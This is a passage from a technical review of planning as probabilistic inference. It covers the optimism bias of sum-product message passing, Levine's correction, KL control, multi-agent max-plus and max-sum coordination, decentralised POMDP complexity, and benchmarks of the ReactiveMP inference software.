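xᵀ(AᵀΛ'A)x + 2xᵀ(AᵀΛ'B)u + uᵀ(D + BᵀΛ'B)u
```

We can now integrate out u with the Gaussian message rule from the previous section, and add the state's own cost C. The result is

```
Λ = C + AᵀΛ'A − AᵀΛ'B (D + BᵀΛ'B)⁻¹ BᵀΛ'A
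```

This is the Riccati recursion, which control engineers use to solve the regulator. In state x, the belief over the action has mean −(D + BᵀΛ'B)⁻¹BᵀΛ'Ax, which is the regulator's optimal action.

For example, let the state be a single number and set A, B, C and D to 1. The recursion becomes Λ = 1 + Λ'/(1 + Λ'). The precision is 1 at the last step. Working backward, it rises to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and settles at 1.618. The mean action settles at −0.618x, so each step removes about 62% of the error.

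Rudolf Kalman had already noticed that his filter and the regulator obey equations of the same form, and he paired the regulator's matrix with a covariance. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) shows why this pairing does not extend to non-linear problems, and pairs the matrix with a precision instead. Todorov's result is for continuous time, and his estimation problem has random noise in place of an action variable. The match requires this noise to have covariance BD⁻¹Bᵀ. The graph above meets this condition automatically, because integrating out an action with precision D contributes that covariance.

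Inference no longer agrees with classical control when the dynamics themselves are noisy. In the regulator problem, noise raises the expected cost but does not change the best action, which is still −0.618x in the example. Adding noise with variance 1 to the transition factor shrinks the mean action under inference to −0.366x. The belief also assigns the noise a mean of −0.366x, so half of the expected correction to the state comes from noise.

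### A sure reward against a gamble

The same error is easier to see in a single choice. One action gives a reward of 1 for certain. The other gives 3 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 1 and 0.9, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the sure thing. The messages are

```
sure reward:   exp(1)                      = 2.72
gamble:        0.3 × exp(3) + 0.7 × exp(0) = 6.73
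```

Under a uniform action prior, inference therefore picks the gamble with probability 6.73 / (6.73 + 2.72), or 71%.

For stochastic dynamics, the recursion for Q is

```
Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + log Σ p(x' | x, u) exp V(x')
                        x'
```

and the exponential lets the best outcomes dominate. Levine traces the problem to the fact that conditioning on optimality changes the beliefs about chance events as well as those about actions. Given the gamble and O = 1, the probability of winning is 0.3 × exp(3) / 6.73, or 90%, although the true probability is 30%. The planner behaves as if it had some control over its luck.

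Bad outcomes have little effect on the message because an exponential cannot fall below zero. If losing the gamble has a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the message only drops from 6.73 to 6.03, and inference still chooses the gamble 69% of the time. For a robot, a 30% chance of hitting an obstacle lowers a path's message by at most 30%, however serious the collision.

Toussaint and Storkey's method does not have this problem, because it makes the probability of success proportional to reward instead of exponentiating the reward. Dividing the rewards in the original choice by 3 gives success probabilities of 0.333 and 0.3, and the greedy update chooses the sure reward at once. The gentler update multiplies the odds in favour of the sure reward by only 1.11 per round, so it takes 44 rounds to reach a 99% probability of choosing it.

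### When a planner can influence chance

There is a class of problems for which 6.73 is the right number. *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, an earlier paper by Todorov, introduced a model in which the controller chooses the transition probabilities directly. Left alone, the state follows "passive" dynamics p(x' | x). The controller can replace these with any π(x' | x) that avoids impossible transitions, but it pays the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, on top of a cost c(x) for being in state x. If v(x) is the lowest expected cost from x onwards and z(x) = exp(−v(x)), then

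```
z(x) = exp(−c(x)) Σ p(x' | x) z(x')
                  x'

π(x' | x) is proportional to p(x' | x) z(x')
```

The Bellman equation ordinarily requires a search over actions, but here the minimisation has a closed-form solution, which leaves an equation that is linear in z. This equation is exactly the sum-product rule for a backward message, so inference gives the optimal policy.

Suppose the gamble works this way, with a passive winning probability of 0.3. The controller raises it to 0.90, which gives an expected reward of 2.69 and a KL penalty of 0.78. The net value is 1.91, the logarithm of 6.73. Optimism is therefore justified if the planner can really improve its odds for this penalty, but a robot on a slippery floor usually can't.

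Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) called this approach KL control in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* and used it to apply approximate inference to problems with large state spaces. Unlike expectation maximisation, KL control needs only one backward pass, but the cost must be a function of the state plus a KL divergence. They acknowledged that many control problems do not fit this form.

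Their experiments gave early but mixed evidence on scaling. In one task the planner moves blocks between neighbouring positions on a ring until they reach a target arrangement, with a separate variable for the height of each stack. Exact inference for four blocks, six positions and eleven steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Loopy belief propagation found a correct plan in every case with four positions, but failed to converge with more positions, almost regardless of the number of blocks. A form of generalized belief propagation took longer but found a correct plan in every case they ran. In a harder version without a target arrangement, where the planner only had to gather the blocks, ordinary belief propagation gave no reliable result. The generalized method handled 40 blocks and eight positions over 80 steps, taking about an hour of computing per step.

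Belief propagation did better in a game where ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares could each catch a hare alone or pair up to catch a stag. The joint state has 400¹⁰ values. Kappen and colleagues first had to break the reward factor, which involved every hunter, into factors of at most three variables. The outcome then depended on a parameter λ that divides the rewards, so a smaller λ makes them larger. At λ = 10 the hunters all went for hares, and at λ = 0.1 they cooperated wherever a stag was within reach. The number of rounds of message passing rose quickly as λ fell, and for very small λ the messages sometimes failed to converge within 500 rounds.

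By then, robot planners had begun to use loopy message passing. Toussaint and Goerick's *Probabilistic inference for structured planning in robotics* applied it to reaching movements of a humanoid's upper body that had to avoid collisions.

### Holding the transitions to the true dynamics

Levine's remedy for optimism is to let inference change the policy and nothing else. He looks for the best approximation to the optimistic distribution among those of the form

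```
q = p(x₁) · π(u₁|x₁) · p(x₂|x₁,u₁) · π(u₂|x₂) · …
```

in which the starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities. Minimising the variational free energy over such q maximises expected reward plus policy entropy, now for stochastic dynamics as well. The recursion becomes

```
Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + Σ p(x' | x, u) V(x')
                    x'
```

with V still the soft maximum of Q. The planner now averages the values of the next states themselves, where before it averaged their exponentials. In terms of messages, it takes a geometric mean in place of an arithmetic one. The gamble's message falls from 6.73 to exp(0.9) = 2.46, below the 2.72 of the sure reward. If losing costs 1,000, the message is practically zero.

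The planner still gambles 47.5% of the time in the original problem, because the entropy bonus outweighs a difference of 0.1 in expected reward. To reduce this randomness, one multiplies all the rewards by a constant. Levine writes the constant as 1/α and calls α a temperature. As α goes to zero, the policy approaches the classical optimum. Without the remedy, larger rewards have the opposite effect:

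| Rewards multiplied by | Gambles under ordinary inference | Gambles with true transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 71% | 47.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 27% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.7% |

Scaling the rewards down takes less computation, but it works only for a single decision. When R is small, exp(R) is close to 1 + R, so averaging exponentials ranks actions by expected reward. In this example, ordinary inference makes the sure reward more probable once the multiplier is below about 0.10. The difference is tiny, but a planner could take the most probable action. With several steps, small rewards leave the policy for later steps almost uniform, so the planner evaluates its first action as if it were going to act at random afterwards. It would again choose the wrong room in the earlier example.

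*On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* shows how to avoid the randomness without changing the scale. It proves that if the search covers only deterministic policies, minimising the KL divergence to the optimistic distribution is equivalent to solving a classical stochastic control problem. A deterministic policy has no entropy, so no entropy bonus distorts the choice.

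Levine calls the remedy "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from graphical models. Planning as inference was appealing because one could write down the graph and run any standard algorithm on it. Now the transition factors need their own rule, and a general-purpose sum-product program will give the wrong policy. Work from 2024 expresses the change as an entropy term in the free energy, called the planning correction. The new rule also requires the designer to give collisions a finite penalty. If a collision has a factor of zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the rule treats any action with even a minute chance of a collision as infinitely bad.

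The entropy bonus makes a planner try varied actions, but it does not favour those that would provide useful information. This matters most when the planner doesn't know the dynamics. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) addresses that case and recommends K-learning, which it presents as a modification of Levine's framework.

### One map, several message rules

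Palmieri and colleagues put these methods on the same factor graph and showed that they differ only in how messages pass through two kinds of block. One block averages over next states and the other combines actions. Applied to the gamble, where the sure reward has a message of 2.72, four of their rules give:

| Rule | Over next states | Over actions | Gamble's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product | Σ p · m | sum | 6.73 |
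| Max-product | max p · m | maximum | 6.03 |
| Levine's remedy | exp(Σ p · log m) | sum | 2.46 |
| Dynamic programming | exp(Σ p · log m) | maximum | 2.46 |

Max-product is also optimistic, because it plans for the single best combination of action and chance outcome. When the dynamics are deterministic, the choice of rule over next states makes no difference, so sum-product coincides with Levine's remedy and max-product with dynamic programming.

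They compared the rules on a map of 17 × 23 squares, based on an intersection on the Stanford campus, where a simulated pedestrian heads for one of several exits. Each step carries a penalty of 1 on a walkway, 10 on a street, 20 on grass, 30 on an obstacle and 0 at an exit. Under every rule the pedestrian reaches an exit from any starting square and prefers walkways to streets, but the preferred directions differ in places. Max-product keeps all the equally good directions at a square and gives almost no weight to the rest, while the other rules tend to blur these alternatives. Softening the maximum in dynamic programming makes the pedestrian consider more options and can send it along a different path.

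The rules differed much more in speed. Palmieri and colleagues repeated each recursion until no value changed by more than 0.00001:

| Rule | Iterations |
|---|---|
| Max-product | 11 |
| Sum-product | 29 |
| Dynamic programming | 120 |
| Levine's remedy | 128 |

They consider this a point in favour of the probabilistic rules, but they do not report the expected cost of the resulting policies, and the recursions converge to different answers, so the evidence is weak. By definition, dynamic programming has the lowest expected cost of the four. The other rules' optimism may explain part of their speed, since a planner that gives little weight to bad luck has fewer long detours to account for.

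The costs on this map are large enough for optimism to change which route is chosen. Suppose a short route takes two steps on a walkway but carries a 30% risk of a slip that adds 20 to the cost, while a safe route takes four steps. The short route has an expected cost of 8, and the safe route 4. Sum-product and max-product both choose the short route because its message is about 0.095, roughly five times as large as the safe route's 0.018. Dynamic programming and Levine's remedy choose the safe route.

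## Several decision makers on one graph, since 2001

Thirty robots that each choose between two actions have about a billion possible joint actions. If each robot's payoff depends only on its own action and those of a few others, message passing can find a good joint action without checking every combination. In the work described here, the decision makers, called agents, all aim to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

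### Splitting the team's payoff

In 2001, Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, described such problems with a coordination graph. It has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that must coordinate directly. Their example has four agents in a ring:

```
Q = Q₁(u₁,u₂) + Q₂(u₂,u₄) + Q₃(u₁,u₃) + Q₄(u₃,u₄)

(u₁)──(u₂)
  │     │
(u₃)──(u₄)
```

Only Q₂ and Q₄ involve agent 4, so it can work out its best response to every combination of u₂ and u₃, and the payoff that results:

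```
e(u₂,u₃) = max [ Q₂(u₂,u₄) + Q₄(u₃,u₄) ]
            u₄
```

The function e then replaces Q₂ and Q₄. Eliminating agents 3 and 2 in the same way leaves a function of u₁ alone. Agent 1 picks its best action, and the others look up their responses in the reverse order of elimination. With ten actions per agent, this takes about 2,100 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for trying every joint action. For a ring of 20 agents, it takes about 18,000, compared with 10²⁰.

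This is the variable elimination described earlier, with maxima in place of sums and addition in place of multiplication. It always finds the best joint action, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the treewidth of the graph. If the exponentials of the payoffs are treated as factors, the best joint action is the MAP setting.

MAP inference was a poor way to plan when it also maximised over chance events. Guestrin and colleagues avoid this by averaging over chance before they maximise. Each agent's Q is its immediate reward plus an expected value for the next state:

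```
Q_j(x, u) = r_j(x, u) + Σ p(x' | x, u) h_j(x')
                        x'
```

Here h_j is one piece of an approximate value function and depends on only a few components of the state. A single linear program, solved in advance, sets the weights of the pieces. At every step, the agents observe the state components that matter to them and pass messages to choose a joint action. The policy's quality depends on the choice of pieces and is not guaranteed in general.

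They tested the method on simulated computer networks in which each agent decides whether to reboot one machine. Rebooting repairs a machine but loses its current job, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With 30 machines there are more than 10²⁸ states. For each type of network, the running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. The policies also earned more reward than those of two earlier methods, in which agents learn from shared rewards or shared values. On a "ring of rings", however, value pieces that covered pairs of neighbouring machines made the treewidth too large for the problem to be solved.

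### Max-plus and its anytime version

Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, replaced elimination with loopy message passing. Let fᵢ be agent i's own payoff and fᵢⱼ the payoff it shares with a neighbour j. The message from i to j is

```
m_ij(u_j) = max [ f_i(u_i) + f_ij(u_i, u_j) + Σ m_ki(u_i) ]
            u_i                               k
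```

where k runs over i's other neighbours. Each agent adds its incoming messages to fᵢ and picks the action with the largest total. This is the max-product rule in logarithms, and its name is max-plus. A message is always a function of one agent's action, so with n actions per agent it takes only n² evaluations, however dense the graph is. In exchange, max-plus has no guarantee of converging on graphs with cycles.

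Kok and Vlassis compared max-plus with exact elimination on 3,000 random graphs of 15 agents, with between 8 and 37 edges. They drew every payoff from a normal distribution and ran max-plus for 100 rounds. With five actions per agent, there are about 30 billion joint actions. Elimination was faster on graphs where agents averaged fewer than 2.5 neighbours. At about five neighbours, it took 23.8 seconds on average, while max-plus took 10 milliseconds. With ten actions per agent, elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs that averaged more than four neighbours.

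Max-plus came close to the best payoff within a few rounds on the sparsest graphs. On denser graphs, its average payoff was lower, and individual runs swung between good and bad joint actions. To fix this, the program computed the team's total payoff after each round and kept the best joint action found so far. Max-plus then found near-optimal joint actions on all the sets of graphs, though dense graphs needed more rounds.

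This is better evidence for interruptible planning than the theoretical arguments in the first section, because Kok and Vlassis measured the payoff at every possible stopping time. It also shows that the messages alone were not enough, since the interruptible version needs the total payoff, which no single agent can see.

Their distributed version therefore adds a second kind of communication. It uses a spanning tree, a tree of edges that reaches every agent, which all the agents know in advance. When an agent suspects that the joint action has improved, it starts an evaluation. The agents freeze their current choices and add up their payoffs from the leaves of the tree to the root, which sends the total back down. Each agent then stores its current action if the total is the highest so far. No processor holds the whole model, but one broken link in the shared tree would stop the evaluation.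 The timed experiments ran on a single computer.

### One round of max-sum

A separate research community studied the same problem under the name distributed constraint optimisation. Each agent controls a variable, each constraint gives a score to each combination of values for a few variables, and the agents look for the assignment with the best total. Each agent knows only the constraints that involve its variable. Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) brought message passing to these problems in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, with a focus on sensors that had 8 kilobytes of memory and unreliable radios.

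In max-sum, each agent has a variable for its action and a factor for its payoff, and the factor connects to every variable that affects this payoff. Take three agents in a row that each choose left or right. An agent loses 1 for each neighbour that makes the same choice. Agent 1 also has a slight preference for left, worth 0.1 if it goes left and −0.1 if it goes right. Agents 2 and 3 have the opposite preference. The graph is

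```
(u₁)──[U₁]──(u₂)──[U₃]──(u₃)
 │           │           │
 └──────────[U₂]─────────┘
```

Even this small graph has cycles, because agents 1 and 2 affect each other's payoffs, as do agents 2 and 3. Farinelli and colleagues point out that such graphs nearly always have cycles.

All messages from variables start at zero. To compute the message from U₁ to u₂, suppose first that agent 2 goes left. Agent 1 can then go left for 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, or right for −0.1, so the best value is −0.1. If agent 2 goes right, agent 1 can go left and get 0.1. The message is therefore (−0.1, 0.1), with the value for left written first. The full set is:

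| Agent | From U₁ | From U₂ | From U₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | none | (0.2, −0.2) |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| 3 | none | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) |

After one round, agent 1 chooses left, agent 2 chooses right and agent 3 is undecided. Each variable then sends each of its factors the sum of what it received from its other factors. In the second round, agent 3's sum becomes (0.3, −0.3), so it chooses left. The joint action is now left, right, left, which is the best one. But the sums are wrong, because the loops count some preferences more than once. The sums for agent 2's options differ by 0.6, while the true difference in the team's payoff is 0.2.

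To send a message, U₂ must consider all 2³ = 8 combinations of the three agents' actions. As in the sum-product rule, this number grows exponentially with the number of agents that the factor joins, but it doesn't depend on how many other agents are in the network. If a factor joins an agent to eight neighbours, there are 3⁹, or about 20,000, combinations when each agent has three actions, and a billion when each has ten.

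A payoff that is a sum of pairwise terms, as in this example, can be split into separate two-agent factors, which brings the computation back to n². Other payoffs don't allow this reduction. Kok and Vlassis note that any graph can be converted to pairwise form, but the conversion adds an artificial agent whose actions are all the combinations of the original agents' actions. Pruning can help in particular cases. In *Decentralised Coordination of Mobile Sensors Using the Max-Sum Algorithm* (2009), Stranders, Farinelli and colleagues used it to speed up the computation by as much as 92% for five moving sensors.

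### How well it works on graphs with cycles

Farinelli and colleagues tested max-sum on graph colouring, where neighbouring agents try to choose different colours. On random graphs and grids that had a perfect solution, max-sum produced at best a fifth as many conflicts over 50 rounds as two simpler methods. In one of these, the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA), each agent switches to its best response with a fixed probability. Agents in both simpler methods tell their neighbours only which action they currently prefer, not how much each action is worth to them. Farinelli and colleagues say this is why such methods often settle on poor solutions.

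The results were much worse on 40 harder graphs, most of which had no perfect colouring. Max-sum often cycled without settling. Farinelli and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that each agent also counted conflicts between its neighbours. This brings no new variables into the factor, so messages cost the same as before, but every run converged. The conflicts in this table are averages in excess of the optimum:

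| Agents | Max-sum runs that did not converge | Max-sum conflicts | Conflicts with changed payoffs | DSA conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 2.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 14 | 55% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 64% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 73% | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The changed version converged in 10 to 13 rounds, while DSA took around 40 and often failed to settle. The changed version's advantage in solution quality is less certain, since the standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.4 and DSA did slightly better in two of the four rows. Farinelli and colleagues had no theory of why the change worked.

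Their evidence on communication is stronger. With 25 agents, an exact elimination method needed one message of 1.6 million numbers, and even with 10 agents its largest message would not fit in the sensors' memory. A max-sum message in these problems holds three numbers. In simulation, max-sum still performed well when 90% of messages were lost, because agents keep resending much the same information. It also ran on real sensor nodes, which changed colour to avoid clashes as people moved them around.

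This comes close to the test of fully distributed planning proposed in the first section, with separate machines, local radio links and, in simulation, lost messages. But each agent was choosing a colour, with no future steps to plan for, and the hardware run was a demonstration without measurements. The moving nodes do show that agents can update their links as they go, which is one strength of the approach. Most later work assumes a fixed coordination graph, according to *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021).

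### Damping and splitting

*Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting* (Cohen, Galiki and Zivan, 2020) is a larger study of ways to handle oscillation. It covers 50 instances each of random problems with 50 or 100 agents, graph colouring, meeting scheduling, and networks with a few highly connected agents. Each algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds in the damping experiments and 2,000 in the splitting experiments.

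Damping improved max-sum drastically, and the best results generally came from heavy damping, with a weight of 0.9 on the old message and 0.1 on the new one. Even so, most runs did not converge. On the problems with 100 agents, damped max-sum's solution at any given round was worse than DSA's. But when the agents kept the best solution found so far, as in Kok and Vlassis's anytime version, damped max-sum beat DSA on every type of problem except graph colouring at the heaviest damping.

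Cohen and colleagues conclude that max-sum does best when it does not converge. Damping makes its oscillations smaller, so the agents visit many good solutions and keep the best one they find. For graph colouring, heavy damping made the messages converge more often but made the recorded solutions worse. In computing probabilities, the rule of thumb was that convergence signalled a good answer. The difference makes sense because agents can evaluate a joint action by adding up its payoffs, whereas checking a probability requires the exact inference that message passing was meant to avoid.

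Damping also slows the spread of information. On a tree, damped max-sum still finds the optimum, but Cohen and colleagues construct a chain where overturning an initial preference takes 44 extra rounds at a damping weight of 0.9, and 7 at 0.5. Agents that know only their neighbours cannot tell whether their graph is a tree, so they cannot safely turn damping off.

Factor splitting reduces this delay. It replaces each factor with two whose payoffs add up to the original, for example two halves. Each half receives full-size messages but has only half the original payoffs, so messages from the rest of the network outweigh the local payoffs sooner. In the chain example, splitting one factor reduces the 44 rounds to 7. With even splits and heavy damping, max-sum usually converged to good solutions within a few tens of rounds. A split of 95% to 5% led to more exploration and, after about 500 rounds,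 to better solutions. When the ratio varied widely at random from one payoff to the next, the messages never converged.

Splitting does not work well without damping. Two constraints in a row form a tree, which ordinary max-sum solves exactly. Splitting both constraints creates cycles, and in an example from Cohen and colleagues, max-sum then oscillates between poor solutions. With damping that weights old and new messages equally, it reaches the optimum after 17 rounds.

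For distributed planning, combining splitting with damping is probably more important than either technique alone, since it finds good solutions without any agent learning the team's total payoff. Ruozzi and Tatikonda (2010) prove in *Message-Passing Algorithms* that such a scheme converges, but their proof requires certain conditions and a damping coefficient of 1/n. In a team of 100, each new message would then have a weight of only 1%, and the agents would have to know the team's size.

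The best amount of damping varies between problems, and tuning it by hand is laborious. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (2022) uses a neural network to adjust the damping and the weight of each neighbour's messages as the algorithm runs.

### From one choice to many steps

Max-plus and max-sum choose one joint action for given payoffs. In a sequential problem, the payoffs must include the value of later steps. Guestrin and colleagues computed this value in advance, and Kok and Vlassis let the agents learn it from experience. A more ambitious approach is to put every action at every step on one graph and run loopy belief propagation on it.

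Wu and Khardon (2022), in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, tested two ways to use inference for planning, with a single planner and states made of many variables. The backward method assumes that the total reward is high and infers the most probable actions, as the planners in the previous section do. The forward method uses belief propagation only to estimate the reward of a given plan, and improves the plan by gradient search. They ran both on 60 problems from a planning competition, looking up to nine steps ahead and replanning after each action.

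The forward method did better. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the forward planner was a mature system and the backward one ran for at most 100 rounds without damping. Still, the result suggests that loopy message passing is more reliable for evaluating plans than for choosing them.

### When agents see different things

So far, the agents could exchange messages before every action. If they cannot, each has to act on its own observations. This makes the problem harder, and better messages cannot remove the added difficulty.

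Suppose two robots each look down their own corridor, which is independently blocked with probability one half. Each then chooses the left or right exit. They succeed if they choose different exits when both corridors are blocked, and the same exit otherwise. Robots that can talk always succeed. Robots that cannot talk succeed at most 75% of the time, for example by always going left. To do better, they would have to succeed in all four combinations of blocked and clear corridors. When robot 2's corridor is clear, robot 1 must choose the same exit as robot 2 whether its own corridor is blocked or clear, so robot 1 can never vary its choice. The same argument applies to robot 2. They would therefore also choose the same exit when both corridors are blocked, and fail.

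The general model is a decentralised POMDP. It has one state and one shared reward, but each agent receives its own observations, and each agent's policy maps its observation history to an action. In an ordinary POMDP a belief over states can replace the history, but here no agent can compute the team's belief because it does not know what the others have seen. Its best action depends on the others' entire policies, because it has to account for what they would do after every history they might have had.

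For horizons shorter than the number of states, finding the best policy is P-complete in an MDP, so it takes polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete in a POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved that the same problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) when two or more agents see different things. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore exist, and they expected exact algorithms to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

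The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether given types of tile can cover a large square grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. It turns this into a game in which the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are adjacent and the tiles are incompatible, or if the corner square gets the wrong tile. Since neither agent knows the other's square, the team can avoid all losses only if both policies describe the same complete, valid tiling. If the agents could compare squares before answering, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together. The environment reveals the squares' coordinates one binary digit at a time, so it needs few steps to pick them, and a short description can encode an enormous grid.

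This difficulty appears even with two agents. Their coordination graph is a single edge, so it has no cycles and max-plus is exact on it, but each variable now stands for a whole policy. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, an agent can have 31 different histories and therefore 2³¹ (about two billion) policies. The payoff table for the pair has about 5 × 10¹⁸ entries. Local messages save work when a problem has many agents with few options each, so they don't help with two agents that each have billions.

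### Planning for a team by expectation maximisation

One way to make the problem manageable is to limit what each agent can remember. Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference Techniques for Scalable Multiagent Decision Making*, give each agent a finite-state controller, which is a small memory q with three sets of probabilities:

```
start:         ν(q)
action:        π(u | q)
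next memory:   λ(q' | q, y)
```

With two memory states, two actions and two observations, there are only 128 deterministic controllers, regardless of the horizon. But the best controller of a given size may be worse than the best policy with unlimited memory.

They fit the controllers with Toussaint and Storkey's expectation maximisation method. The hidden variables include every agent's memory as well as the state, so the method adjusts how the agents update their memories as well as how they act. The inference uses information about the whole team, but each agent's probabilities depend only on its own memory and observations, so the agents can follow the resulting policy without communicating.

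Each round increases the expected reward or leaves it unchanged, so the method can be stopped after any round and the latest policy will be at least as good as every earlier one. It can still settle on controllers that are not the best of their size. The guarantee that the expected reward never falls also requires exact inference. Kumar and colleagues describe a related method that approximates the messages to handle more agents, but its policies can get worse from one round to the next.

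They reach larger teams by restricting how agents interact. If the value of a joint policy is a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents, the inference splits into separate calculations for these groups, and neighbouring agents combine the results by passing messages. One such model is a sensor network in which agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's states or observations. On problems of this kind, the method handled up to 20 agents with about 3.5 billion joint actions, more than the best existing methods could handle. On smaller problems, it found better policies than nonlinear programming, the previous leading approach, and was about ten times faster.

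These results are consistent with the proof of Bernstein and colleagues, because the method searches for good controllers of limited size and scales to many agents only where their interactions are weak.

### Computing a policy together and acting apart

Whether agents share the work of planning is a separate question from whether they can act without communicating. The methods in this section combine the two differently:

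| Method | Who does the planning | What agents need while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Guestrin and colleagues | One computer in advance, then the agents | Messages at each step |
| Max-plus and max-sum | The agents | Messages for each choice |
| Kumar and colleagues | One computer, or many in parallel | Only their own observations |

Guestrin later moved the first stage to the agents too. In *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs*, each agent models a small part of the system and solves small linear programs, and the agents exchange messages to make the overall plan consistent. They still exchange messages while they carry out the plan.

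The definition of fully distributed planning used so far covers only how the plan is computed. A team could meet it and still fail when its radios stop working, if its policy relies on agents communicating. Conversely, a central computer can prepare controllers for robots that will never communicate.

If robots have enough bandwidth for max-sum, they may also be able to share their observations. The team then faces an ordinary POMDP with a large joint action, which is easier in principle than a decentralised one. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) plans for this case by splitting the value of a joint action, given all the agents' observations, into one term per edge of a coordination graph. Max-plus or elimination then finds the best joint action. But every term depends on the whole team's observations, so these must reach agents far beyond immediate neighbours.

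## Message passing without a fixed schedule, since 2021

Most of the planners described so far send messages in a fixed order, such as a sweep back from the goal or rounds in which every node updates at once. Bagaev and de Vries (2021) proposed a method without such a schedule in *Reactive Message Passing for Scalable Bayesian Inference*. Each node recomputes its messages when one of its inputs changes, and no outer program decides which node goes next.

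The reasons given for avoiding a fixed schedule come from robots with several sensors. A microphone typically delivers 44,100 samples a second and a video camera 30 to 60 frames, so an engineer who wants one schedule for both has to synchronise them by hand. A schedule also depends on the whole graph. If a sensor fails and its node disappears, the system has to stop and compute a new schedule.

### One update, step by step

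The method borrows from reactive programming, in which the programmer states how values depend on each other. When one value changes, the program recalculates the values that depend on it, much as a spreadsheet does. Here the values are messages and beliefs.

Suppose a robot moves along a line. Its position at step 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, each move adds noise with variance 1, and its sensor has noise with variance 0.5:

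```
(x₁)──[trans]──(x₂)──[obs]──(y₂)
```

Before the sensor reports, the belief at x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2. Then the reading y₂ = 3 arrives and sets off four calculations:

| Calculation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the observation factor to x₂ | 3 | 0.5 |
| New belief at x₂ | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Message from the transition factor back to x₁ | 3 | 1.5 |
| New belief at x₁ | 1.2 | 0.6 |

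The change then spreads to earlier steps. The message from the transition factor to x₂ stays the same because none of its inputs changed. The software is also "lazy", so it skips the last two calculations if no part of the program has requested the belief at x₁.

Each node stores the latest message on every edge. The designer chooses whether a node reacts as soon as any input changes or waits until all of them have. On a graph with cycles, a node's output can eventually change its own input, so the reactions could continue forever. Bagaev and de Vries (2023), in the journal version of the paper, say that a careful choice of reaction rule avoids this. For endless streams of data, they keep only one time step of the graph and use each new belief as the prior for the next step. Between observations, the system can stay idle or improve an approximate answer.

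### Benchmarks

Bagaev and de Vries tested their software, ReactiveMP, on three standard models from signal processing. The linear Gaussian model tracks a continuous state, as a Kalman filter does. The hidden Markov model has three discrete states with unknown transition probabilities, and the hierarchical Gaussian filter tracks a signal whose volatility also changes over time. They compared ReactiveMP with ForneyLab, an older Eindhoven package that compiles a schedule in advance, and Turing, which draws random samples. All three packages are written in Julia and ran on a 2018 laptop.

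| Model and number of observations | ReactiveMP | ForneyLab, compiling | ForneyLab, running | Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian, 300 | 0.033 s | 1,058 s | 0.012 s | 16 s |
| Hidden Markov, 250 | 0.080 s | 406 s | 0.228 s | 397 s |
| Hierarchical filter, 250 | 0.095 s | 0.6 s | 2.4 s | 6.5 s |

The Turing times are for the smaller of two sample sizes. The paper says that ReactiveMP outperforms existing software "by hundreds of orders of magnitude", but the largest ratio in its results is about 32,000, or four and a half orders of magnitude. Almost all of that difference is ForneyLab's compilation time. On the linear Gaussian model, ForneyLab was nearly three times as fast as ReactiveMP once it had compiled its schedule, though the ReactiveMP times include building the graph. A fixed schedule therefore still makes sense for a model that never changes and runs many times.

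ReactiveMP also handled much larger problems. It took 69 seconds for a linear Gaussian model with 100,000 two-dimensional observations, which has roughly 400,000 nodes. But the time per observation rose from 0.11 milliseconds with 300 observations to 0.69 with 100,000. On the hidden Markov model, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 observations made the run 2.7 times as long, although the paper describes the scaling as linear. The hierarchical filter, for which the program kept only a single time step, came much closer to linear scaling, with 0.38 milliseconds per observation for the small data set and 0.46 for 100,000.

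None of the three models contains an action or a goal, so the benchmarks measure how fast the software interprets data but don't test planning. They don't test robustness either, because no node or sensor failed during the runs. The 2021 abstract called the framework "robust", which the journal version softened to "potentially, more robust".

### RxInfer and Lazy Dynamics

Most people use ReactiveMP through RxInfer, a free toolbox that adds a language for writing models. The user specifies the model and any approximations, and the toolbox runs the inference. De Vries hopes it will do for his field what TensorFlow did for deep learning.

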